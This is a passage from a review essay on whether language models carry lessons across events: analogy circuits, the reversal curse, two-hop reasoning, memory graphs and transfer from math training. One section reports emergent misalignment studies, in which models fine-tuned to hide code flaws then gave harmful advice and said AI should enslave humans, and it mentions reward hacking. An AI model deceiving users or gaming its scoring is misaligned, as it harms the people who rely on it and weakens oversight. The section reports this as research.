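| In total | 61.9% | 49.8% | 55.3% |

The copying results are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tried copying from every layer to every other and reported the combination that worked best, without saying whether the same layers would work on new analogies. Still, many of the errors evidently came from failing to apply the relation.

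A model can have a relation and still fail to use it, because it works out "author of" at one position in the text, and attention has to carry the relation to another position while there are still enough layers left to look up the author of *1984*. Copying worked best when the activation came from no later than the middle layers and went into the early layers of "as", which gave the model more layers in which to use it. Two-hop questions have a similar problem when the model finds the bridge too late. Unlike an edge in a graph on paper, a relation in a language model is usable only once it reaches the right position at an early enough layer. According to Lee and colleagues, people have the opposite difficulty with analogies, finding it hard to extract the relation but fairly easy to apply it.

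Lee and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned versions of such models on stories. Each question had a source story, an analogous story with few words in common, and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. The model saw the options in both orders and had to choose the analogous story each time. To measure how well two stories matched inside the model, the researchers paired a token from one story with a token from the other when their activations were each other's closest match. They then divided the number of pairs by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" paired with "air", and "house" with "lungs".

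When Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly, the source story matched the analogous story better than the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor matched better in most layers. This looks a lot like the one-to-one pairing that structure-mapping theory describes. But Lee and colleagues didn't change the pairings to test whether that changed the answers, so the match might be a result of recognising the analogy rather than how the model recognises it. They also trained probes to tell the analogous stories from the distractors, and the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30. However, only the distractors shared many nouns with the source, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting repeated words.

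### Words that become variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which word meanings can't help. The prompt contains random pieces of words in a pattern, such as "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe" with the last item missing. The first two examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts use the pattern ABB. With two examples, Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right.

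The researchers found three groups of attention heads that do this in stages:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item in each example with the earlier ones. Their output mainly represents the item's role, A or B, rather than the item itself.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect these roles from the finished examples and predict the role of the missing item, in this case A.
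3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the item that fills role A in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it to the output.

A and B work like variables in a program. The model first works out which variable comes next, then looks up its value.

To test this, Yang and colleagues changed an item's role without changing the item, using pairs of examples such as "x y x" and "y x x". Both end in x, but x fills role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the early heads' activations from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer toward the one the other pattern would give. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while random heads had to be nearly all disabled to do the same. A read-out trained on one set of items also distinguished ABA from ABB with more than 98% accuracy in prompts with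 completely different items.

Of twelve other models tested the same way, only versions of GPT-2 lacked clear evidence of all three groups, and they were also bad at the task. The heads in the middle group are largely the same ones that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the three stages exist in a model before it has seen enough examples to do the task well. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none. The examples seem to strengthen a mechanism the model already has.

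This supports a symbolic account of reasoning at least as well as a graph account. The model needs no stored knowledge about "ks" and no edge linking it to anything. The rule applies to whatever fills role A, just as a lesson about hiding faults should apply to a clinic the model has never heard of. A concept graph would need something like this too, since a graph of known things has no node for a new clinic. But the variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular items. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely carries out the three steps only approximately. They suggested this might be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

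A model may develop variables only when it has too many training examples to memorise. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then changed the role of the third item by subtracting its average activation in ABA examples and adding its average in ABB examples, or the reverse. If a model uses variables, this should flip its answer to the one that fits the other pattern. The answer almost never flipped in models trained on 200 different examples, which had memorised them, and always flipped in models trained on 100,000.

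The same thing happened when the researchers made roles predictable from the items. In one version, half of the items filled only role A in training, and the other half only role B. The models still did well on new examples that followed this division, but the share of answers that flipped fell from 98% to nearly zero. The models could do without a variable by learning which items were the A items. Similarly, if only companies hid things in a model's training texts, the model could do well by learning about companies, and might never form a general role for the one who hides something.

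Li and Webb's models developed only one part of Yang and colleagues' mechanism, the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the pattern by rotating activations instead of using the other two groups of heads. Even a plain network with no attention flipped its answers 100% of the time, although nobody knows how it represents the roles. Models that appear to use the same variables can therefore work quite differently inside.

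### Do different analogies use the same parts?

Yang and colleagues also tested letter strings based on "next" and "previous", and word analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The models solved all of these tasks in the same three stages. The heads that mattered for letter strings often also mattered for the ABA and ABB patterns. The overlap was weaker, and some correlations were negative, between synonyms and antonyms and between word analogies and the other tasks. The models therefore use a common procedure, but partly different heads carry it out for different relations. A shared graph could still exist, since it might store different relations in different places, but these results give no particular reason to believe in one.

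Pictures provide better evidence of shared parts. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team that studied the two sets of invented things, gave models a test from child psychology. The model sees two pictures labeled with a made-up word, each showing a row of shapes in the pattern small, large, small. It then chooses which of two other pictures the word also fits. One shows new shapes in the same pattern, and the other reuses the old shapes but breaks the pattern. Neither answer is strictly wrong, but young children tend to match the objects and adults tend to match the relation. When answering directly, GPT-5.4-mini matched the relation 32% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so every time. In three families of open models, larger versions generally matched the relation more often, unlike the larger models in the earlier experiment.

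In two mid-sized Qwen models, activations in the early layers grouped the pictures by their objects, and those in later layers grouped them by their relation. Activations in the smallest Qwen model never switched to grouping by relation. In Gemma-4-26B, disabling the three attention heads that most favoured the relation reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. It also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about grids of coloured squares, by more than disabling three random heads did.

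Minegishi and colleagues found these heads by comparing trials where the relational match was picture A with trials where it was picture B. The heads might therefore have carried the choice of letter rather than the relation. But that can't easily explain the drop on ARC-AGI-1, where the model fills in a grid rather than choosing a letter, so at least some of these heads probably have a more general role.

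But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it matched the relation 100% of the time even with all three heads disabled. In the written reasoning that the researchers examined, models described the pattern in words and then checked it against the new pictures. Once "small, large, small" is in the text, a model can find the same pattern in another picture mostly by comparing two descriptions.

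## Does what a model learns from one event reach other events?

When the carmaker's story is in the prompt, a model can refer back to it while advising the clinic. If the story was only one of the texts in its training data, all that remains of it is some small changes to the model's weights. Claim 4 is mostly about the second case, since nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from training.

Suppose a model learns that Ana Ruiz runs the clinic. In a shared graph, this fact is one edge between two nodes, so the model should be able to follow it in either direction, from Ruiz to the clinic or from the clinic to Ruiz. If it has also learned where Ruiz was born, it should be able to name the birthplace of the clinic's director. If Ruiz resigns, changing that one edge should correct every answer that depends on it. Researchers usually test such predictions by fine-tuning, which is further training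 of a trained model on new texts. They often use invented facts, which the model can't have seen before.

### Forward but not backward

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote each fact in 30 different ways but always kept the name and the description in the same order. Then they asked about it in both directions:

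| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the reverse questions described the film's director, the model assigned Barrington's name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones. The training data also described some other celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, but this made no difference.

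The same thing seemed to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. But when Berglund and colleagues asked about the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

Models easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, so they can evidently infer what it implies. The problem comes from how they learn. Training on "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A, but the reverse question requires it to predict A after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the original sentence doesn't directly train that prediction.

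A concept graph could have the same weakness if its links run only one way, as the pointers between Quillian's nodes did. The reversal curse therefore counts against a graph in which each fact is a single edge that the model can use from either end, but it doesn't rule out every kind of graph.

Models can still learn how two relations are connected. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on texts about invented families. For some families, the texts stated that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. When asked who the son of A is, the models answered correctly more than 95% of the time under the best training conditions. Answering requires linking "father" to "son", but A still comes before B, as in training. When the question also reversed the order of the names, accuracy fell sharply.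 It did not fall sharply for diffusion models, which don't write from left to right.

Models could also learn the link between "father" and "son" as a general rule. When told in the prompt that one person was another's father, they could work out who was whose son, even though neither name had appeared in training. With 10,000 training families, they got 95% of these inverse relations right when the training texts described each family in ten ways, but only 13.5% when the texts described each family once. This is transfer through a relation, as claim 4 describes. But the rule worked best on facts in the prompt. As the number of training families grew, the models got better at applying it to new people and worse at applying it to people from the training texts, probably because they had memorized less about each one.

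### Attempts to lift the curse

One remedy is to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This helps a great deal, but if the model used a shared graph, training on one direction would have been enough.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had apparently overcome the problem. They trained a version of Gemma on sentences with a blank in them, each followed by the complete sentence, so that the model sometimes had to work out A from B. It then correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. When the blank never replaced A, the model answered none correctly. Even in the successful models, the activations for a fact and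 its reverse stayed far apart. A probe also found no consistent step from facts to their reverses. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored each fact twice, once for each direction, though the probe could detect only linear steps.

Another remedy leaves the reverse fact out of the training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They added identity bridges such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which are like the "B is B" facts that helped GPT-2 with two-hop questions. The model then answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

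The explanation again seems to be resemblance. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the name Bob, so the model learns to treat them alike, and what it has learned about the wife of Alice's husband carries over to Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues proved that this works in a one-layer model, but they assumed that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions. A model that has not yet learned how the two relations are connected might not benefit.

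In newer models, the effect on real facts is much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the article up to that point. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the article and 74% when asked in the reverse order. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

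Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models had a choice of answers. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions but fail to recall it. But a list of answers also lets a model turn a reverse question into direct ones. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played. A model that reasons first can list several bands and check each one the same way. Well-known facts also tend to appear online in both orders. The results therefore show that models have become good at answering reverse questions, but not that a fact learned in one order is available in the other.

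### Two facts from separate documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested whether models can combine facts learned from separate documents. They invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one member of each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, with the two facts about each couple in separate documents. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

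The models learned the separate facts and usually answered the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

If the order of the layers were the only obstacle, the models should have reached an accuracy of around 50%, because facts stored at random layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first fact in its early layers and the second in later ones, but this hardly helped. Rewarding it for representing the bridge, Hay, partway through did not help either.

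They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" makes Hay easy to produce as an answer but doesn't create a representation that the model can use to look up another fact. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) similarly proposes that the reversal curse occurs because models represent a concept one way when they read it as a subject and another way when they predict it as an object. If so, the graph has two unconnected nodes for Hay, one where edges arrive and one where edges leave.

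The models did better when both facts were in the same training document. But that may not have involved a hop, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach a direct link between them. The models could also combine facts that were both in the prompt, where attention can reach them together.

In the most informative success, a model combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. Its accuracy on the real facts alone was about 65%, so its two-hop accuracy could not have been much higher than 65%. Llama could not have memorised a shortcut, because no text had connected Hassan-Virtanen with Scala's creator.

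The difference may arise because Scala was already a well-connected concept. It had appeared in many sentences during the model's original training, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer, and the model could apply all those connections to a new fact. Hay had appeared only in a few invented sentences. This is speculation, and Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### When a fact changes

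A new fact can also make old ones false or imply others. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied methods that change a single fact by adjusting some of a model's weights. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Across about 5,000 edits, the leading methods did not consistently update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked best.

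The editing methods, which are much cruder than ordinary training, may have caused some of these failures. But if all these answers depended on one shared edge in the graph, even a crude change to that edge should have affected them together. The failures suggest that a model often has separate routes to related answers, and that an edit changes only some of them.

Models can sometimes draw consequences from facts they learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Owain Evans described one example in a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023). Researchers fine-tuned models on documents about invented chatbots, including a document that said a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German. They then prompted the models to give Pangolin's reply to an ordinary question about the weather. To answer correctly, the models had to apply that description and reply in German.

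This failed completely with only the original documents. After the researchers added 300 rewordings of each fact, models did nearly as well as when the description was in the prompt. When the prompt named Latent AI instead of Pangolin, so that models needed both facts, they did much worse but still better than chance. So the carmaker's story could change how a model deals with the clinic, but a single newspaper report might not be enough.

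### Conclusions that no text states

Evans calls this ability out-of-context reasoning. The model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training, without seeing those facts in the prompt or writing down any steps. It could retrieve the separate facts when it gets the question, or it could combine them during training, so that its weights already contain the conclusion.

The best evidence that models can draw such conclusions comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024). Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on texts that gave only the distances between known cities and a city identified by a code name. The model then stated that the code-named city was Paris and used this to answer other questions about it.

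Identifying the city takes more than one distance. Suppose it is 5,800 kilometres from New York, 6,500 from Nairobi and 9,700 from Tokyo. Each distance gives a circle on the globe, and the three circles meet near Paris. The model may not do this geometry explicitly. If its representations of cities already reflect their locations, training can improve its predictions by giving the code name a representation like that of Paris. Other facts about Paris, such as its country, would then also apply to the code name, much as facts about Alfonso helped Hinton's network with Colin.

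However this works, the model drew one conclusion from many separate documents and could use it with relations that none of them mentioned. A shared store of concepts should make this possible. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

In another of their experiments, a model trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could describe the function f and calculate its inverse. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because the model can work out the inverse from the function's rule. No rule connects Daphne Barrington with her film, so the model has to store that link in whichever direction it will use.

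### A lesson or a change of character?

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes similar results that other researchers got by training on risky financial advice or on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

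Transfer through a shared relation could explain these results. A programmer who hides a flaw and an adviser who hides a risk both deceive someone who trusts them, so a model might learn DECEIVE (assistant, user) from the first case and apply it to the second. The training might instead have strengthened one general trait, such as malice, that affected everything the model did.

Transfer through a relation should be selective. It should make a model deceive users in other kinds of work, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the model's opinions about who should rule the world. A general trait of malice would explain both changes. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so broad misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

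Evidence from inside models also suggests that they learn a trait. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. It found several features associated with misaligned characters, and one for a toxic character controlled the effect most strongly.

The same explanation fits a harmless example. When researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, it also began to act as if it were in the 19th century in other contexts. The training data made a particular kind of speaker more likely, which explains the change without any matching between birds and other subjects. Emergent misalignment shows that what a model learns from one event can reach very distant ones, but it is poor evidence that the relations those events share are responsible. In the carmaker's case,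 the equivalent would be a model becoming suspicious of all companies instead of learning what happens when a company hides a fault.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models can often use facts in the prompt that they fail to use after learning them in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured this difference using texts that contained invented facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the texts or put them in its prompt (all of them, or an eighth for the largest sets). They compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, so it could not write out its reasoning.

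The model answered questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but scored near zero when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had been answers in its training data, whatever the question.

The researchers also used syllogisms with nonsense words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. When fine-tuned on the statements, the model scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because association alone sometimes leads to the right answer. It did much better when the statements were in the prompt instead.

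A third set of facts was closer to a real body of knowledge. It described 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense names, so dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The model read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and had to work out that gruds are rony. It again did better with the texts in the prompt, but the advantage was smaller, and with fine-tuning alone it now had some success even on reversals. Related facts may have helped, since a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to think that eagles are birds, even if it can't reverse "birds include eagles".

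The hardest questions were about categories for which the texts stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that, which was difficult even with the texts in the prompt. These questions are also the most similar to the clinic's case, where a model may know little about the new event except what kind of event it is.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's skill at working with information in a prompt to improve its training data. They had a language model rephrase each sentence, including in reverse. They also gave it all the texts and had it write down what followed from each one combined with the others. A model fine-tuned on the original texts and these inferences scored nearly perfectly on the celebrity test, and this method often did better than putting the original texts in the prompt.

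This narrows the gap because the model draws the conclusions earlier, while the facts are in its prompt, and training then stores those conclusions as further facts. Somebody still has to choose which conclusions to write down, and any large collection of texts supports far too many to list. The experiments also used only one model and mostly nonsense words, which may have affected the size of the gap.

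An alternative is to train models to reason about what they have already stored. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that this skill carried over to new sets of facts, whereas the benefit of rewriting the data was limited to the data used. But this method had limited success with questions that a model can't answer by chaining several facts from training.

### Bringing the episode back

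In experiments from the first half of the 20th century, rats explored mazes that contained food and water. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored both, but when researchers put them back in the maze hungry, they hurried to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something that has no use at the time. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that language models are bad at this, and that the reversal curse is one example of this failure.

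Their clearest test used codebooks, each of which listed a code for each of 40 symbols. They trained small models from scratch on texts that gave the codebooks and on messages written in code. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in a coded message. The models could recite these entries from memory, and could use them to encode a message if the codebook was in the prompt. When it wasn't, the models almost always failed to encode messages made up of those symbols.

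The researchers then added an episodic memory, a store of past training texts that could be put back into the model's prompt. For each question, they supplied at least one relevant text, usually along with some irrelevant ones. Models then did very well on the codebooks and on reversals. Irrelevant texts alone helped little, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more text in the prompt.

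Models also had to learn how to use a retrieved text, which depended on training examples where information early in a text helped with something later in it. Without such examples, accuracy was about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right text in the prompt. In a version of the maze experiment, retrieval helped artificial agents reach objects they had passed but never had as a goal, though they still did much worse than with familiar goals.

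The researchers chose the relevant text themselves, so the models did not have to find it, the step at which most people failed in Gick and Holyoak's experiments. Finding the right text is easy for a reversal, because the question and the original fact share a name. But a question about the clinic shares no names with the carmaker's story, so a system that searched for similar words would probably bring back other stories about clinics.

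### Graphs of lessons outside the model

Several groups have built stores of past lessons that agents can search themselves. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) organises its store as a graph. After a task, the system writes a short summary of what happened, as a skill if the task went well or a warning if it didn't. Each summary becomes a node. The system then finds the most similar existing summaries and adds an edge from the new one to each whose similarity reaches a set threshold.

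When a new task arrives, the system finds the summaries most similar to it and then spreads outward along the edges. If q marks the starting nodes, the score of every node is updated repeatedly by the formula

new scores = α × q + (1 − α) × (scores passed along the edges),

where each node divides its score equally among its neighbours. Suppose that a question about the clinic matches a lesson about medical records. That lesson is linked to one about hiding mistakes, which is linked to the carmaker's. With α at 0.5, the three scores settle at 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. With α at 0.2, they settle at 0.38, 0.44 and 0.18, so the carmaker's lesson has a better chance of selection even though it doesn't resemble the question. This is spreading activation, much as Collins and Loftus described it.

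A small additional model learns to choose α for each task and how strongly to prefer lessons that have helped before over those that only look relevant. The system measures how much the retrieved lessons help by running tasks with and without them and comparing the scores. It adds the chosen lessons to the prompt of the main model, whose weights never change.

For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the average score on ten sets of questions rose from 51.9% without memory to 69.6% with it. The best competing method scored 62.1%. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the lead over the best competitor was smaller, at 4.5% of the competitor's score. On tasks that took many steps, the lead was 21.4% with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger.

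Changing how the system spread along the graph reduced performance, so the edges seem to help. But links between memories aren't enough by themselves. Mem0, which also links memories, scored only 52.4% with the smaller Llama, hardly better than no memory. An average over many questions also can't show how often a lesson helped with a distant event rather than another problem of the same type.

The edges in ExpHarness mean only "similar to". Other systems come closer to a concept graph. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a graph, shared by several agents, that links lessons by labeled relations as well as by similarity. *OpenKAGE* (2026) uses a language model to merge different agents' experiences into a graph of concepts and relations, and excludes names that make sense only to one agent, such as "day 3". In *EvoWeave* (2026), nodes are states and edges are operations that lead from one state to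 another. Placeholders replace specific people and things, so a lesson about a carmaker that hid a fault could become a lesson about any organisation that does so. *Experience Graphs* (2026) contrasts such structures with plain records of past sessions, which an agent can search but can't follow from one step to the next.

These systems could well carry a lesson from the carmaker to the clinic, but people designed them, as with the SYNAPSE memory graph. Engineers decide what counts as a node and which relations to record, and a separate program searches the graph. The model uses a lesson once it is in the prompt, which models already do fairly well. Feng and colleagues moved the graph and its search model to a different main model, where the two together worked better than either moved alone, so the lessons were never part of the original model's weights.

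## Does practice on one kind of problem help with another?

A model that can't carry a fact from one question to another, such as the carmaker's loss of its buyers' trust, might still carry a method for predicting what a scandal will do to any company. If it does, the two problems may share relations, as claim 4 requires. But practice may also have given the model general habits, such as checking its work or breaking a problem into parts, which would help with almost anything.

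### Where a method comes from

The direct way to find out what a model learned from a document is to train it again without that document. Doing this for many documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function.

If a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of three examples, 2, 4 and 9, the weight is 5. Without the 9, it would be 3. An influence function estimates this change by calculating how fast the weight would start to move if the 9 counted for slightly less, then extending that rate until the 9 counts for nothing. The 9 is 4 above the weight and makes up a third of the data, so the estimate is 5 − 4/3 = 3.67. This is a change in the right direction, but too small. The estimate is more accurate when each example is a tiny part of the data, as a document is for a language model.

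The influence of a document on a language model's answer is

−∇f · H⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L lists how the model's error on the document would change with each weight, H⁻¹ allows for how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place, and ∇f lists how the log-probability of the answer would change with each weight. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues calculated these scores for 5 million training documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

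Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. For most pairs of factual questions, the documents' scores were not correlated in this way, so each fact seems to depend on its own documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The top documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code.

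This is good evidence that the models had learned a method rather than a list of answers. But a document's influence on one type of reasoning question mostly didn't predict its influence on another type. The models applied the method for slopes to new slope problems, which are much more alike than problems about brakes and blood tests.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored later fine-tuning and measured influence only through the MLPs, although much of the computation for analogies and roles seems to happen in attention. Some of the correlation came from how the documents laid out their steps, but probably not most of it, because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

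### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer over a longer distance. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics questions alone. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for right answers to its own attempts. These were their average scores, in percent:

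| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the four scores the paper lists average 51.0.) "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions. Reinforcement learning helped with everything, while imitation made performance outside reasoning much worse. Most of imitation's gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. Without that test, the average hardly changed.

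Two studies from 2026 suggest that imitation did badly partly because of how Huan and colleagues set it up. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak transfer when they trained their model on each mathematics solution once. When they trained it on the same solutions eight times, its scores on several other subjects fell at first, then rose above where they were before training.

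Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, evened out the amount of training data, because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each question and imitation only one solution. With about 138,000 solutions, including many with wrong final answers, imitation matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning, scoring 42.6% against 42.5% for Qwen3-8B. However, half of those solutions came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. When imitation used only solutions from an outside model, it scored 39.7%.

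Some of these gains and losses have little to do with reasoning. In one of Hou and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would get about 10%. The model must often have failed to give its answer in the expected format. Format errors before training can also make the training look more effective than it is. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the untrained model scored 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it didn't follow the answer format. Imitation raised this to 55%, partly by teaching the format, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%.

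### Habits that help almost anywhere

Ren and colleagues also compared different kinds of solutions. Some of theirs came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B's scores, in percent, were:

| Solutions used in training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
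| The same mathematics, with only a short summary of the steps | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a number game, helped more with competition mathematics than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. Longer answers give a model more computation, which may account for part of the difference. It's hard to see which relations Countdown shares with graduate-level science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up habits such as backtracking and checking. Training on programming solutions improved competition mathematics almost nine-tenths as much as training on mathematics did. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained almost nothing in competition mathematics from Countdown.

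Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues counted such habits in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). They trained a model with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics at either stage. After imitation, the model solved 23% of hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 tries, up from 16%. Its written reasoning on those problems contained an average of 4.0 checks, up from 0.1.

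Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved to 29%, but the model then backtracked 80% less often. A version that also rewarded unusual reasoning when the answer was right restored much of the backtracking and raised the share solved to 36%. Success on a single try rose only from 1.5% before training to 3.2% after, so the model could solve more problems but not reliably.

The habits can't explain all of that improvement. The version with the extra reward solved 16 problems that no other version solved, in 24 successful attempts. Three of those attempts contained the patterns of guessing and backtracking the researchers looked for. The patterns were about eight times as common in these successes as in failed attempts, but the other 21 successes didn't contain them.

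Habits also spread to unrelated tasks where they are useless. When Huan and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model for a resignation email, it wrote 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked lower, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement-learning model wrote 14 such tokens. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to put boxes around its answers to mathematics questions. It also boxed its answers on 10.3% of prompts unrelated to mathematics, and on 94.5% if its training texts also stated a reason for the boxes.

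Transfer also often works in only one direction. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any of four subjects improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Shared relations between puzzles and mathematics problems would not easily explain this, because practice on either should then help with the other. A likelier explanation is that models have already read a great deal of mathematics, and almost any practice in reasoning helps them use it.

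*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models to match a teacher model's predictions on programming or science questions, and the models got better at mathematics. The choice of teacher had a larger effect than the choice of subject. A model trained this way may be acquiring the teacher's general abilities, whatever the questions are about.

### Learning about zero

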